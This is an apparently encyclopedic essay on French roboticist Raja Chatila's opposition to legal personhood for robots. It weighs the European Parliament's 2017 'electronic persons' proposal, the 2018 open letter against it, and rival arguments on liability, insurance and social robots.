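# Raja Chatila's opposition to legal personhood for robots and AI systems

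## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

Raja Chatila is a French roboticist who opposes giving robots and other AI systems legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. In one clause of its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots should one day become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Chatila, who opposed this proposal, holds that a machine is an object and that responsibility belongs to the people and organisations who design, sell, deploy and use it.

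Chatila earned his doctorate in Toulouse in 1981 for work on robot navigation. He made his career at the CNRS, France's national research agency, where he directed a large robotics laboratory in Toulouse and then the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics in Paris, part of what is now Sorbonne University. In 2014 and 2015 he was president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. He later chaired the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of AI and then joined the European Commission's expert group on AI. The case for electronic persons starts from a claim about what robots can do, which is within Chatila's field, although he is not a lawyer.

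### Persons and liability in law

Lawyers use the word "person" more widely than other people do. Anyone or anything with legal personality can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings have it because they are human, and the law calls them natural persons. Companies and associations, which are legal entities, have it because legislators decided to grant it. A company can owe money that its shareholders do not owe, but it needs human beings to sign its contracts and run its affairs. Its legal personality does not imply that it thinks or feels. In Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?*, legal scholars recount that when they put this question to a mixed audience, many of the non-lawyers assumed at once that it meant treating robots as human beings.

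The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her hip. Civil liability is the duty to compensate her, and it does not always depend on fault. Under strict liability, she has to prove only that she suffered damage and that the robot caused it. Criminal guilt exposes an offender to punishment by the state and normally requires intent or at least negligence. Moral responsibility is the blame somebody deserves, whatever the courts decide. An engineer who ignored a warning about the robot's brakes may deserve a lot of blame even if her employer's insurer pays all the compensation. The Parliament chose to begin with civil liability. It proposed that robots themselves could owe compensation, and nobody was suggesting that they be prosecuted.

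### The victim who cannot prove fault

The drafters were responding to a difficulty with existing liability law. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a producer had to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it had not been careless, but the victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Alternatively, the victim could seek compensation from an operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm.

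The Parliament argued that a robot that learns from its own experience can defeat both routes, because its behaviour depends partly on what it encountered after it was sold. The producer can say that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner can say that she followed the manual and could not have foreseen the accident. The victim then faces several possible defendants who blame one another. In the Parliament's view, the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool.

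Contracts raise a similar problem. Libération's *«Accusé BXV 2000, levez-vous!»* (2017) imagined a connected refrigerator that orders three hundred bottles of champagne, although nobody can find a technical fault in its algorithm. It is unclear whom the customer should ask to cancel the order. The Parliament also worried about machines that choose their own trading partners and negotiate terms.

The resolution conflates two problems. In the first, a human was at fault but the victim cannot prove it. In the second, called a responsibility gap, allegedly no human can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Better evidence helps with the first problem, and the Parliament recommended a "black box" to record what advanced robots do and why. Strict liability already offers an answer to the second, since it does not require anyone to be at fault. The Parliament itself acknowledged that manufacturers,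 operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Its argument therefore exposes a weakness in the 1985 directive, which requires victims to prove a defect, but does not show that no human or company can be held liable.

### Paragraph 59, option by option

In paragraph 59 the Parliament asked the Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions" as part of the impact assessment for a future law, and listed six examples:

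- (a) Compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot. Producers or owners would have to take out cover, as car owners do.
- (b) A compensation fund, to pay where no insurance does. The clause is oddly broken: the fund is "not only" to serve this purpose, and then the sentence stops. The European Parliament draft of May 2016 had the missing half, in which the fund would also handle investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services.
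- (c) Limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a compensation fund or joins in taking out insurance.
- (d) A choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee at the time of sale and regular contributions over the robot's lifetime.
- (e) A registration number for each robot in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the fund's limits and the contributors.
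- (f) Electronic personality.

The limited liability in (c) could have left victims undercompensated, but the Parliament restricted its scope. Under paragraph 52, except in cases of property damage, a future law should not limit the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. A cap could therefore apply to damage to a car but not to a leg injury. Limited liability in (c) is also separate from electronic personhood in (f), so a legislator could limit what manufacturers pay without making robots legal persons.

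Under option (f), legislators would "in the long run" give robots a legal status of their own. The most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament added that electronic personality could "possibly" apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. Its working definition of a smart robot required at least some physical body, so a program running on a server would not have qualified.

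In paragraph 56, however, the Parliament stated that "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", at least for the time being. It also wanted liability to depend on the instructions and training a robot had received, with the trainer bearing more responsibility the longer the training and the greater the robot's capacity to learn.

The draft had gone further on both points. It would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", and it did not include the words "in the long run". It also contained a sliding scale that reduced other parties' responsibility as the robot's autonomy increased. This is close to what opponents of electronic personhood fear most, that a manufacturer will be less liable because its machine is more intelligent. Members removed the scale before the vote, so criticism of it applies to the draft and not to the resolution.

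The resolution was not binding. The European Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The law firm Dentons explained to its clients that the Commission could decline to draw up a directive as long as it justified the refusal. In an annex, the Parliament listed what it wanted the directive to contain. The measures on liability included compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund, but not electronic persons, which were only to be studied.

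### The case for electronic persons

Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, steered the text through the Parliament. She was vice-chair of the Legal Affairs Committee and chair of its working group on robotics when she gave an interview for Robohub's *A European perspective on robot law* (2016). In Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, she argued that companies need legal certainty and citizens need protection, and that neither is possible if every country writes its own rules. A driver might, for example, have to stop his autonomous car at the border. She was also blunt about the misunderstanding that the Maastricht scholars ran into: "There is no way a robot should be treated like a human being". These are good reasons for a common European liability law but not yet for option (f), because insurance, a fund and a register would address all of these concerns.

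Alain Bensoussan, a Paris lawyer who had been promoting a "robot personality" since 2013, defended the status itself. In *Droit des robots*, a July 2015 interview in the law journal *Recueil Dalloz*, he proposed a new category between persons and things, with rules for identifying robots, tracking them and compensating their victims. He cited the company as a precedent for the legal recognition of non-human entities, though he granted that the reasons for recognising companies are quite different. Renaud Champion, an industry representative who was preparing a white paper on robot law with him, also drew on company law at a French parliamentary hearing that December. He suggested that a robot need not become a full subject of law but might, like a company, have its own assets and capital.

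The Parliament never explained how an electronic person would pay its debts, but its other options suggest an attractive arrangement that doesn't rely on science fiction. The pedestrian with the broken hip would look up the robot's number in the register and claim against the robot's own fund. She would not need to know whether the designer, the trainer or the owner made the mistake, because all three would have paid into the fund and could settle responsibility among themselves later. The champagne merchant would also have a counterparty able to pay.

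Bensoussan's deeper argument is weaker. He held that a robot able to set its own rules, even within limits that humans fix, has some residual freedom that could be the basis of its legal existence. The Parliament described a robot's autonomy as "purely technological", and Bensoussan did not explain how such autonomy becomes a freedom that matters in law. In Planète Robots' *Réflexions sur la personne robot* (2018), he pointed to feats of AI, such as beating a go champion and writing news stories. These show that machines are capable, but not whether liability law fails when such machines cause damage.

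In the same article, he also denied that he wanted to make robots the equals of humans or to release manufacturers from liability. The scheme he proposed in the 2015 interview supports this. The supplier of the AI would be liable first, then the user, because the robot learns from use, and then the owner, while the manufacturer would remain liable for safety defects. But all of these are natural persons or ordinary companies, so it is hard to see what legal personality for the robot would add. He also conceded that existing rules could handle most of the robots then in use.

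### Nevejans's objection

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, had attacked the idea before the Parliament had a text. She and Chatila both spoke at the French hearing on 10 December 2015. *Les robots et la loi* (Le Déaut and Sido, 2016) includes the record of that hearing. Chatila spoke about the state of research. He explained that where a person sees a desk, a robot has only a mass of points in three dimensions that might be an obstacle. He said that what a driverless car should do in an emergency was a completely open question, and that philosophers, roboticists and lawyers were working together on who would be responsible. In the closing debate he spoke about technical standards. His well-known arguments against personhood came in later interviews.

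Nevejans called robot personality a "faux débat", a false debate. She said that conscious robots did not exist and that discussing their legal status distracted from the real questions. She also saw no general legal vacuum. In most cases, she said, courts could adapt existing law, though autonomous vehicles above a certain level of automation were an exception.

Stéphane Pénet, of the French insurers' federation, gave the best evidence for her argument at the same hearing when he described how French law treats road accidents. The insurer of a vehicle involved in the accident pays the victim without first establishing who was at fault. It then tries to recover the money from someone else, such as the maker of a faulty system or the operator of the road. Pénet thought this would work just as well for autonomous cars, provided that somebody remained in charge of the vehicle. This arrangement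 gives victims what the register and the fund were supposed to provide, without making the car a legal person. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, who chaired the session, concluded that most speakers saw no need for robots to have legal personality.

The following year the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee commissioned Nevejans to study the draft resolution. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) called the electronic person "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Her main argument compares robots with companies, which can act in law only because human beings stand behind them. If a human also stands behind the robot, its legal personality is an elaborate fiction with no purpose. If no human does, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own has to act in law by itself, which she considered impossible and likely to remain so for a long time.

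The half about robots acting alone is convincing for the robots of 2016. The other half needs more argument, because every company also has human beings behind it, and people still find companies useful for keeping one pool of assets separate from another. An electronic person might do the same. To show that it would be pointless, Nevejans also needs her claim that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far better. That claim is plausible, and Pénet's account of road accidents supports it, although he was speaking of cars and the champagne order is a different kind of case.

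She also objected that the status would bring rights, and asked whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. The draft did mention rights and payments to robots for their services, so these questions were not mere mockery. The text that the Parliament adopted in February 2017 contained neither, so the objection has much less force against it. Finally, she worried about the symbolic effect of calling a lifeless thing a person, which she thought would blur the line between humans and machines and may eventually lower humans to the rank of machines. Companies have long been legal persons without any such effect, though the comparison is imperfect because some robots, unlike companies, have a face or a voice.

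Nevejans accepted that damage from a learning robot might be hard to trace to human error, and that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking, but she objected to electronic personhood as the remedy. She finished her study in October 2016, and when Parliament voted four months later, it kept the proposal in a more cautious form. In 2018, as the RENFORCE Blog (2018) reports, she wrote an open letter asking the Commission to drop the idea, and Chatila was among those who signed.

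## Chatila's argument from the crashed aircraft and the robot Sophia

Chatila set out the core of his case before the 2015 French hearing. In CNRS Le Journal's *Real Humans revu par les chercheurs (2)*, he comments on a Swedish television series about humanlike household robots, some of which rebel. The interview dates from 2014 or earlier, since CNRS Le Journal's *Les robots ont-ils le sens de l’humour ?*, written before January 2015, links to it.

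### The autopilot and the chain of responsibility

Some lawyers claimed that robots should one day have rights and answer for their acts. Chatila called this absurd and gave the example of an aircraft that crashes during an automatic landing. Nobody thinks of prosecuting the landing system. Investigators look for the causes and for the people and companies who may have contributed to them. The maker may have designed the system badly, the company that installed it may have ignored the recommendations, and the pilot may have switched it on in the wrong flying conditions.

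Chatila thought this chain of responsibility would be the same for robots, even very advanced ones. After an accident, investigators would ask who programmed the robot, who bought it and who put it into service. Every link is a human or an organisation run by humans. He thought future robot law should refine these chains.

The example is about criminal responsibility, which the Parliament never proposed for robots. The chain is still useful for civil liability, because a victim who wants compensation also needs to know whose decisions led to the accident.

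Chatila was harsher about giving rights to robots, which he called "total nonsense", and said the people who talked about it were after easy publicity. He argued that a machine cannot be compared to a living being, and that there is no more reason to give rights to robots than to tables or shelves. Other French specialists talk in the same way. In *Les revendications de droits pour les robots*, Charles Corval (2023) describes eight interviews he held in 2019 with roboticists and theorists of robotics. One of them, Sophie Sakka, suggested checking whether a speaker has used the word "robot" properly by replacing it with "vacuum cleaner" or "coffee machine" and seeing if the sentence still makes sense.

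The comparison with furniture supports a moral claim, that a machine cannot deserve blame or protection. Chatila's legal claim, that the law should direct victims to the people and organisations in the chain, does not follow from it. A company is not alive either, yet it has legal personality. A legislator could accept Chatila's view of machines and still give a robot a bank account for victims to claim against. To rule that out, Chatila needs an argument about the consequences of such a law, and he gave one in 2018.

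### What Chatila says about machine consciousness

The CNRS journalist remarked that things would change if robots ever acquired consciousness and free will. Chatila replied that we cannot even define consciousness in human beings. He could imagine a machine so sophisticated that its behaviour would convince observers it was conscious, but said this would not be enough. He did not believe that a machine would ever have feelings. He could program one to smile, or to say "ouch" when he bumped into it, and people would then see their own emotions in what was only the result of a calculation.

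For Chatila, behaviour does not prove consciousness. That is a reasonable warning about robots with programmed smiles, but he does not say what would count as proof, so it is hard to know what could change his mind. The legal study *Should android (robots) be given legal personality?* is more open to robot personality. It finds none of the usual arguments for it convincing, but treats self-awareness as the one question on which the decision could rationally depend. Even so, consciousness would mainly affect whether a robot deserved protection, and a conscious robot with no money would still be a poor source of compensation.

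### Machines that learn after they are sold

The aircraft analogy is weak in one respect, because an autopilot does not learn in use. Its engineers fix its rules before delivery, so investigators can compare what it did with what it was supposed to do. A robot that keeps learning in someone's home may behave in ways its maker never specified.

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, built a general argument on this difference. He held that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. In his simplest example, a man who burns his house down with a candle that works normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.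 No one can write a manual that specifies behaviour a machine acquires later.

Matthias imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change the way it walks. By experimenting, it finds that galloping saves battery power, and one day it gallops into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias added that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn, so an error need not mean that anyone built it badly. If it runs on a neural network, engineers can test its behaviour but cannot directly inspect what it has learned. He concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

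Bruno Maisonnier, the founder of the French company Aldebaran Robotics, reasoned in much the same way. Corval quotes a passage he wrote for a 2015 book on robot law by Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, in which he concluded that probably nobody would be "morally" responsible for what a learning robot did.

A good reply in support of Chatila's view is that human beings still chose to deploy the machine. The maker of the galloping dog decided to let its gait change after the sale and to sell it to families with small children. The maker could have limited the dog's speed. Matthias half conceded this in a footnote about a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor. He wrote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning about their dangers. He called this a different point, but it may be the one that matters to the injured child's family.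 Matthias also mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion too broad. Lack of control may be a reason not to blame the manufacturer, but it does not rule out strict liability.

Philosophers still disagree about the moral half of the problem. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* treats the existence of a responsibility gap as an open question and names Matthias and Robert Sparrow as philosophers who think there is one.

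Chatila does not settle how to divide the blame among the candidates in his chain. His remarks in the CNRS interview show how hard this can be. He cited aviation studies which found that people trust machines too much and often give up control they should keep. A pilot who defers to a system that usually notices more than he does may be careless, or he may be doing what his training encouraged. Chatila raised the same difficulty about driverless cars, where either the driver or the car may have missed an obstacle and it is unclear which should take over.

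Chatila suggested ways to make the chain easier to trace. Users should know a machine's limits, and its operator should always have access to information about its current state. *Quel statut légal pour les robots ?* (Niedercorn, 2014) reports his view that a robot should tell its user what it did in the user's absence and explain it. In 2018 he added that the organisation running an AI system should have to explain how it works and open its training data to checks for bias, though he admitted that methods for explaining learning systems were not yet fully developed. These measures would help investigators establish what happened, but investigators would still have to decide whether, for example, a manufacturer's warning shifts most of the blame to a parent who ignored it.

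### Sophia and the fear of confusion

Chatila gave his fullest statement on legal personality on 25 October 2018, before a committee of deputies preparing the revision of France's bioethics law. The hearing lasted half an hour, and a good part of it was about predictive medicine (Assemblée nationale, *Audition du Pr Raja Chatila*, 2018). He thought it would be difficult to regulate the development of androids, robots made to look human, because they would be too hard to define in law. But he considered it very important not to give robots legal personality, because people might confuse human beings with machines and the designer might escape responsibility.

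Chatila argued that the confusion arises because androids imitate human looks, behaviour and emotions. Legislators generally create rights when they want to protect something, and if people can mistake a machine for a person, they will fairly easily come to want rights that protect the machine too. In his view, a legal personality created only for liability would therefore open the way to rights.

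His example was Sophia, a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics introduced in 2016. Sophia has a lifelike face, and people wrote many of its answers in advance. In October 2017, eight months after the Parliament's resolution, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it was making the robot a citizen. Chatila told the deputies that the country wanted to show its interest in new technology. He called the case one example among others of a slippery slope that could become widespread.

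Sophia is weak evidence for a slippery slope from liability to rights, because Saudi Arabia granted the robot citizenship, apparently for the publicity, without first making robots liable for damage. Commentators then wondered whether Sophia could vote or marry. The case is better evidence of confusion, since a face and some scripted conversation were enough for a government to offer a machine, at least for show, a status meant for human beings.

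Alain Bensoussan's writing is better evidence for the slope. In 2018 he denied wanting to make robots the equals of humans. But in an article on his law firm's website (Alain Bensoussan Avocats, 2020), he wrote that a robot person would have rights and obligations that "would assimilate it to a natural person". He listed dignity, along with liability and traceability, as an essential element of the scheme. He may have meant dignity in a narrow sense, since the charter that he and Jérémy Bensoussan drafted, which Corval summarises, limits a robot's right to dignity to the personal data it stores. Even so, a proposal about compensation had come to include the language of human rights, much as Chatila feared.

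Xavier Breton, who chaired the hearing, remarked that New Zealand had given legal personality to a river. Chatila did not respond to the example, although it is a serious counterexample. Nobody mistakes a river for a human being, so legal personality does not cause confusion by itself. His argument also depends on the machine resembling a human, which makes it a stronger argument against legal personality for androids than for a delivery robot on wheels. Yet he told the deputies that the confusion was possible whatever form the machine took.

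Jean-Louis Touraine, the committee's rapporteur, asked what France should do if other countries granted robots legal personality. Chatila answered that Europe was powerful enough not to fear what came from elsewhere, and cited its data protection regulation as an example it had set. He said Europe should go on treating a machine as an object and should not think that having a computer makes it able to make decisions. Imported machines would have to meet European standards, and Europe should refuse to recognise any foreign label that likened them to humans, since nothing and no one could force it to do so.

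This works well for physical products. If a foreign care robot injures someone in Lyon, a French court can apply French law to the company that sold it, whatever the robot's legal status in its home country. Contracts might be harder, because European courts routinely deal with companies formed under foreign law and would need a reason to treat a foreign electronic person differently.

### Attachment to social robots

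Chatila worried about confusion before the 2017 proposal and continued to worry about it afterwards. In the CNRS Le Journal interview, he objected to advertising that presented two Aldebaran robots, Pepper and NAO, as endearing companions. He thought users should be perfectly aware that such robots are only objects, or else elderly or disabled people in particular might become dependent on them. At the 2015 hearing, he said that androids from Osaka University were blurring the boundaries between robots and human beings.

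Chatila was later one of five members of the working group behind *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots* (2024), an opinion of COMETS, the CNRS ethics committee. It covers physical robots as well as chatbots that people use as friends, coaches or imitations of dead relatives. The committee found that the better a machine simulates human behaviour, the more readily users attribute consciousness and feelings to it. It also found that people tend to bond with a machine even when they know what it is. If that is right, making users aware that robots are objects, the remedy Chatila proposed in 2014, is not enough.

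The opinion gives some support to his claim that confusion does not depend on a machine's form. The committee described American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who grew so attached to their mine-clearing robots that they wanted them repaired rather than replaced, and sometimes risked their lives to avoid losing one. But it noted that a social security chatbot that gives only factual answers does not encourage bonding. It admitted that it was too early for clear, scientifically validated conclusions, and called for large, long-term studies.

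These people became attached without any law. Companies had designed products that encouraged attachment, and those products would have the same effect even if no parliament discussed electronic persons again. Chatila's step from attachment to his legal conclusion assumes that calling robots persons in law would make the confusion worse. That is plausible, but the committee was not studying legal status and offered no evidence on it. Its recommendations are about research and design. For example, it asked researchers to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of giving robots a human form. Chatila raised a similar question in 2014 when he asked whether a robot that washes dishes needs to look like a person.

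### The liability shield

Chatila told the deputies that a designer who deploys a system must answer for its consequences and malfunctions, as with any other technology, and that legal personality for the machine might release the designer from that responsibility. This argument does not depend on psychology. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who also sat on the 2024 working group, made the same point in an interview with Grégory Aimar. He said that legal personality would be a screen between the victim and the company that designed the robot, and a way of protecting manufacturers.

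An invented case shows how such a liability shield would work. A care robot drops a patient and causes 100,000 euros of damage. The robot is an electronic person with 20,000 euros of its own. If the law allows a claim only against the robot, the patient recovers 20,000 euros and bears the other 80,000 himself, however rich the manufacturer is. If he can also claim against a manufacturer that is liable and solvent, he recovers the full 100,000.

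The shield would also weaken the manufacturer's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose the manufacturer could have prevented this one by spending 50,000 euros on a better grip. A manufacturer that expects to pay 100,000 euros in damages has a good reason to spend the money. If it can lose only the 20,000 euros it put into the robot's fund, it saves 30,000 euros by doing nothing.

Supporters of electronic personality can answer that the scheme could be designed better. Niedercorn reports that lawyers in RoboLaw, a European research project, had imagined a robot that holds assets to compensate victims. The Bensoussans' charter gives the robot capital and a legal representative, but also requires insurance. The European Parliament also listed compulsory insurance among its options. With such insurance, the insurer would pay the missing 80,000 euros in the invented case.

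The reply is correct about the shortfall if the cover is large enough, but a policy capped at 50,000 euros would still leave the patient 30,000 euros short. On the day of the Parliament's vote, Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the European insurance industry's federation, expressed concern about a blanket compulsory scheme for producers, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017).

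Insurance also leaves open whether the designer is held responsible. If only the robot's owner pays the premiums, the manufacturer may still have little reason to improve the grip. The insurer needs to be able to recover the payout from the manufacturer, as French motor insurers can after a road accident. With that right, the patient gets his 100,000 euros and the designer remains answerable, so Chatila's objection no longer applies. But an insurer can do all of this for a robot that is somebody's property, so the robot doesn't need legal personhood.

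The drafting of a real scheme would determine whether it preserved that recourse, and Bensoussan's wording from 2020 is not reassuring. He wrote that liability would inevitably run "in cascade" and that the designer would not necessarily be held liable. That could be fair if, for instance, a hospital had ignored the instructions for the robot, but it could also be the loophole that Chatila had in mind.

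There is less evidence that manufacturers wanted a shield. Many of the specialists Corval interviewed suspected that industry might exploit the idea of robot rights, but he found this hard to establish. Several Aldebaran executives had supported the Bensoussans' publications but remained very cautious about the legal solution itself.

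## The 2018 open letter to the European Commission

### Origin and signatories

Nevejans wrote the letter in March 2018, when the Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics. In her call for signatures, *AI and Robotics* (Nevejans, 2018), she explained that she feared the communication might endorse legal personality for autonomous robots. A technology fair in Lyon later posted the call on its website. She modeled the letter on an open letter of Elon Musk's, and more than 100 people had signed hers by the time of the call. Gizmodo listed Chatila among the prominent signatories, along with Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield.

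Reports give different numbers of signatures because the list stayed open. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, counted 156 experts from 14 countries on 11 April, just before the letter became public. Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, reported that Delvaux was responding to 162 experts two days later. The undated article *Is there any legal liability for robots?* in UP' Magazine gives 220, and the RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* gives 257 as of 8 June. Supporters could sign on a website, where moderators checked each name before it appeared. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, signed through its president and invited its readers to do the same.

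An open letter collects only supporters, so we can't tell from its 257 signatures how many experts disagreed. But the signatories came from many fields. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* mentions industry leaders, health specialists and politicians as well as researchers and lawyers.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wanted the EU to regulate robots. They began by affirming that European rules on robotics and AI would help keep citizens safe while promoting innovation, and they ended by asking for a workable legal framework centred on protecting users and third parties. Sanja Dogramadzi, a medical roboticist quoted in TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), signed because she wanted governing principles for AI instead of legal status. The signatories quoted and attacked only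 paragraph 59(f), on electronic persons, and did not object to compulsory insurance, the compensation fund or the register.

The full text of the letter in UP' Magazine, translated from French, does not include the argument that legal personhood would shield manufacturers from liability. Nevejans and Sharkey made that argument in the press instead. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers", Nevejans told Delcker, and Sharkey called the Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to avoid responsibility. Delcker also reported that some manufacturers and their affiliates supported electronic personhood, though he named none, and some chief executives had signed the letter against it. Chatila made the liability argument himself that October. It predicts how companies would use the law, and is a better reason to oppose electronic persons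 than most of those in the letter.

### Whether liability would be impossible to prove

The signatories first argued that the Parliament's case for electronic persons rested on a false claim that nobody could prove liability for damage by "autonomous", "unpredictable" and "self-learning" robots. In the English text that Gizmodo quotes, they blamed this claim on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of advanced robots, a shallow grasp of how machines learn, and ideas taken from science fiction and sensational news stories.

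The Parliament had not gone quite that far. It had argued that ordinary liability rules might be insufficient. A victim may be able to prove a claim that is not worth bringing. Suppose a robot lawnmower injures a gardener and causes 8,000 euros of damage, and an expert would charge 10,000 euros to examine its software. The gardener may well be able to prove a defect, but she has little reason to sue unless she is confident of recovering the expert's fee.

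The Italian jurists Bertolini and Episcopo, in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022), support both sides. They consider the responsibility gap only apparent, because the law already makes people pay for harm done by others whom they cannot fully control. An employer, for instance, may have to pay for an employee's mistake, although an employee is far more autonomous than any robot. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who did not sign the letter, made a similar point to Gizmodo: "Your cat makes autonomous decisions, too", but nobody holds the cat legally responsible. Yet Bertolini and Episcopo also find that victims are discouraged from suing by the cost of proving that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. When a human and a machine perform a task together, it can also be hard to divide liability between the human and the manufacturer. These are reasons to reform product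 liability, and they give some support to Delvaux, who told Delcker that she was unsure about legal personality but "more and more convinced" that existing legislation was inadequate.

The claim about robots' abilities is factual, and in 2018 it was well founded. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, two speakers suggested that people could still trace human involvement in what robots did. Participants also had trouble with the Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions without external control. The RENFORCE Blog raises the question of whether even the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, might count as taking decisions. Its writer signed the letter after the seminar because paragraph 59(f) needed more careful drafting and much more thorough research.

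However, the Parliament had proposed a status for robots "in the long run", and evidence about the robots of 2018 cannot rule that out. The evidence does show that the matter was not urgent, which may have been enough for a letter to officials who were about to publish a strategy.

### Human rights for robots

The signatories then considered three possible legal models for electronic personhood. The first was the natural person. They argued that a robot with that status would have human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, and that this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

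Delvaux replied in a press release on 13 April. According to Hansens, she said that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She accused the experts of reading only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had apparently contributed to the work behind it. She added that she preferred the approach in paragraph 53, which would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the risk. She also told Delcker that the Parliament might eventually decide that electronic personality was a bad idea, and that her main aim had been to start a public debate.

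She was right that the adopted text did not propose human rights for robots, so the signatories were attacking a model the Parliament had not chosen. Her other defence, that the Parliament had only asked for a study, is less persuasive. The letter was addressed to the Commission, which still had to decide whether to pursue the idea, so it was reasonable to lobby against it.

The signatories' reasoning is also weak. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that it was circular to argue that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant that robots' rights might conflict with people's rights, the same is true of all rights. He agreed that the robots of the time should not have rights, but objected to ruling out robot rights forever. To show that human rights law forbids robot rights, the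 signatories would have needed to identify a human right that a robot's rights would infringe. A robot's right to a salary, for instance, would not obviously infringe a human employee's right to hers.

Even so, one can reject human rights for robots and still consider a narrower status. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study by Andrea Bertolini, finds individual rights for an artificial agent radically inadmissible, but discusses the equivalent of a company's legal personality as a separate question.

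### Companies and the people behind them

Supporters of electronic personhood had the legal status of companies in mind. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have some sort of legal personality "like companies have", and that this did not mean a robot was conscious or could marry another robot. Delcker traces the idea to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV granted personhood to monasteries.

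Legislators can decide which rights and duties a legal person has. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, notes that most companies in the EU, unlike those in the United States, have no political rights such as freedom of speech. A legislator could similarly allow a robot only to hold a fund and pay compensation from it. Limiting the robot's legal capacities in this way answers the objection about human rights.

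The signatories instead objected to the company model because, they wrote, a company has "human persons behind the legal person to represent and direct it", whereas a robot does not. Somebody would have to manage a robot's money and defend it in court, but a legislator could require every electronic person to have a human representative. Delvaux assured Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the signatories' argument that robots are much less autonomous than the Parliament imagined. If robots are that limited, there are usually people behind them who could represent them.

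Nevejans had given a better version of the objection in 2016, when she argued that a robot's legal personality has no purpose if a human stands behind it. A business that wants to keep a robot's assets separate can set up a subsidiary to own the robot. Pagallo reports that some scholars go further and think an autonomous system could "inhabit" a company under existing law and so gain some features of legal personality. That makes electronic personhood look unnecessary, but it also suggests that the law can accommodate something close to it, so the claim that a robot's status "can't" derive from the company model is too strong.

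Bertolini and Episcopo have a good answer to the objection that electronic personhood is redundant. They point out that bundles of contracts could in principle do everything a company does, but companies are still useful because one legal person is simpler to deal with than dozens of separate agreements. Electronic persons might be worth having for the same reason, if they simplified matters enough to outweigh the risks.

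Another limit of the analogy is that robots can be mass-produced. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Gizmodo that this should make legislators very careful about giving them rights such as the vote. Mass production also matters for compensation. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 robots, each an electronic person with its own fund of 20,000 euros, and the same defect causes 100 of them to injure one person each. If each victim suffers 100,000 euros of damage and can claim only against the robot that caused it, the victims recover 2 million of the 10 million euros they are owed, while the other robots' funds still hold 198 million. A single company that owned all the robots and held the same money could pay every victim in full. So could a shared fund, which was one of the options the Parliament had listed.

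### The trust and the Roman slave's fund

The last model the signatories considered was the trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. According to the translation in UP' Magazine, they objected that trusts are extremely complex, require specialised skills and would not settle liability. A trust would still need a human trustee to take ultimate responsibility for managing the robot.

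The objection that a trust needs a human trustee is odd, since the signatories had just rejected the company model because a robot has no humans behind it, and a trust would provide one. The two objections make sense together only as halves of the dilemma in Nevejans's 2016 study. The objections that a trust is complex and costly are policy judgements. They are sensible for a household robot but weaker for a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose operator already employs lawyers.

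In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo (2018), a law professor in Turin, objects that the letter's list of models is incomplete. He mentions registries, insurance and a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, money or property that the head of a household entrusted to a slave or a son. Roman slaves were not legal persons, but they did business, and the law had to protect both their masters and the people they traded with.

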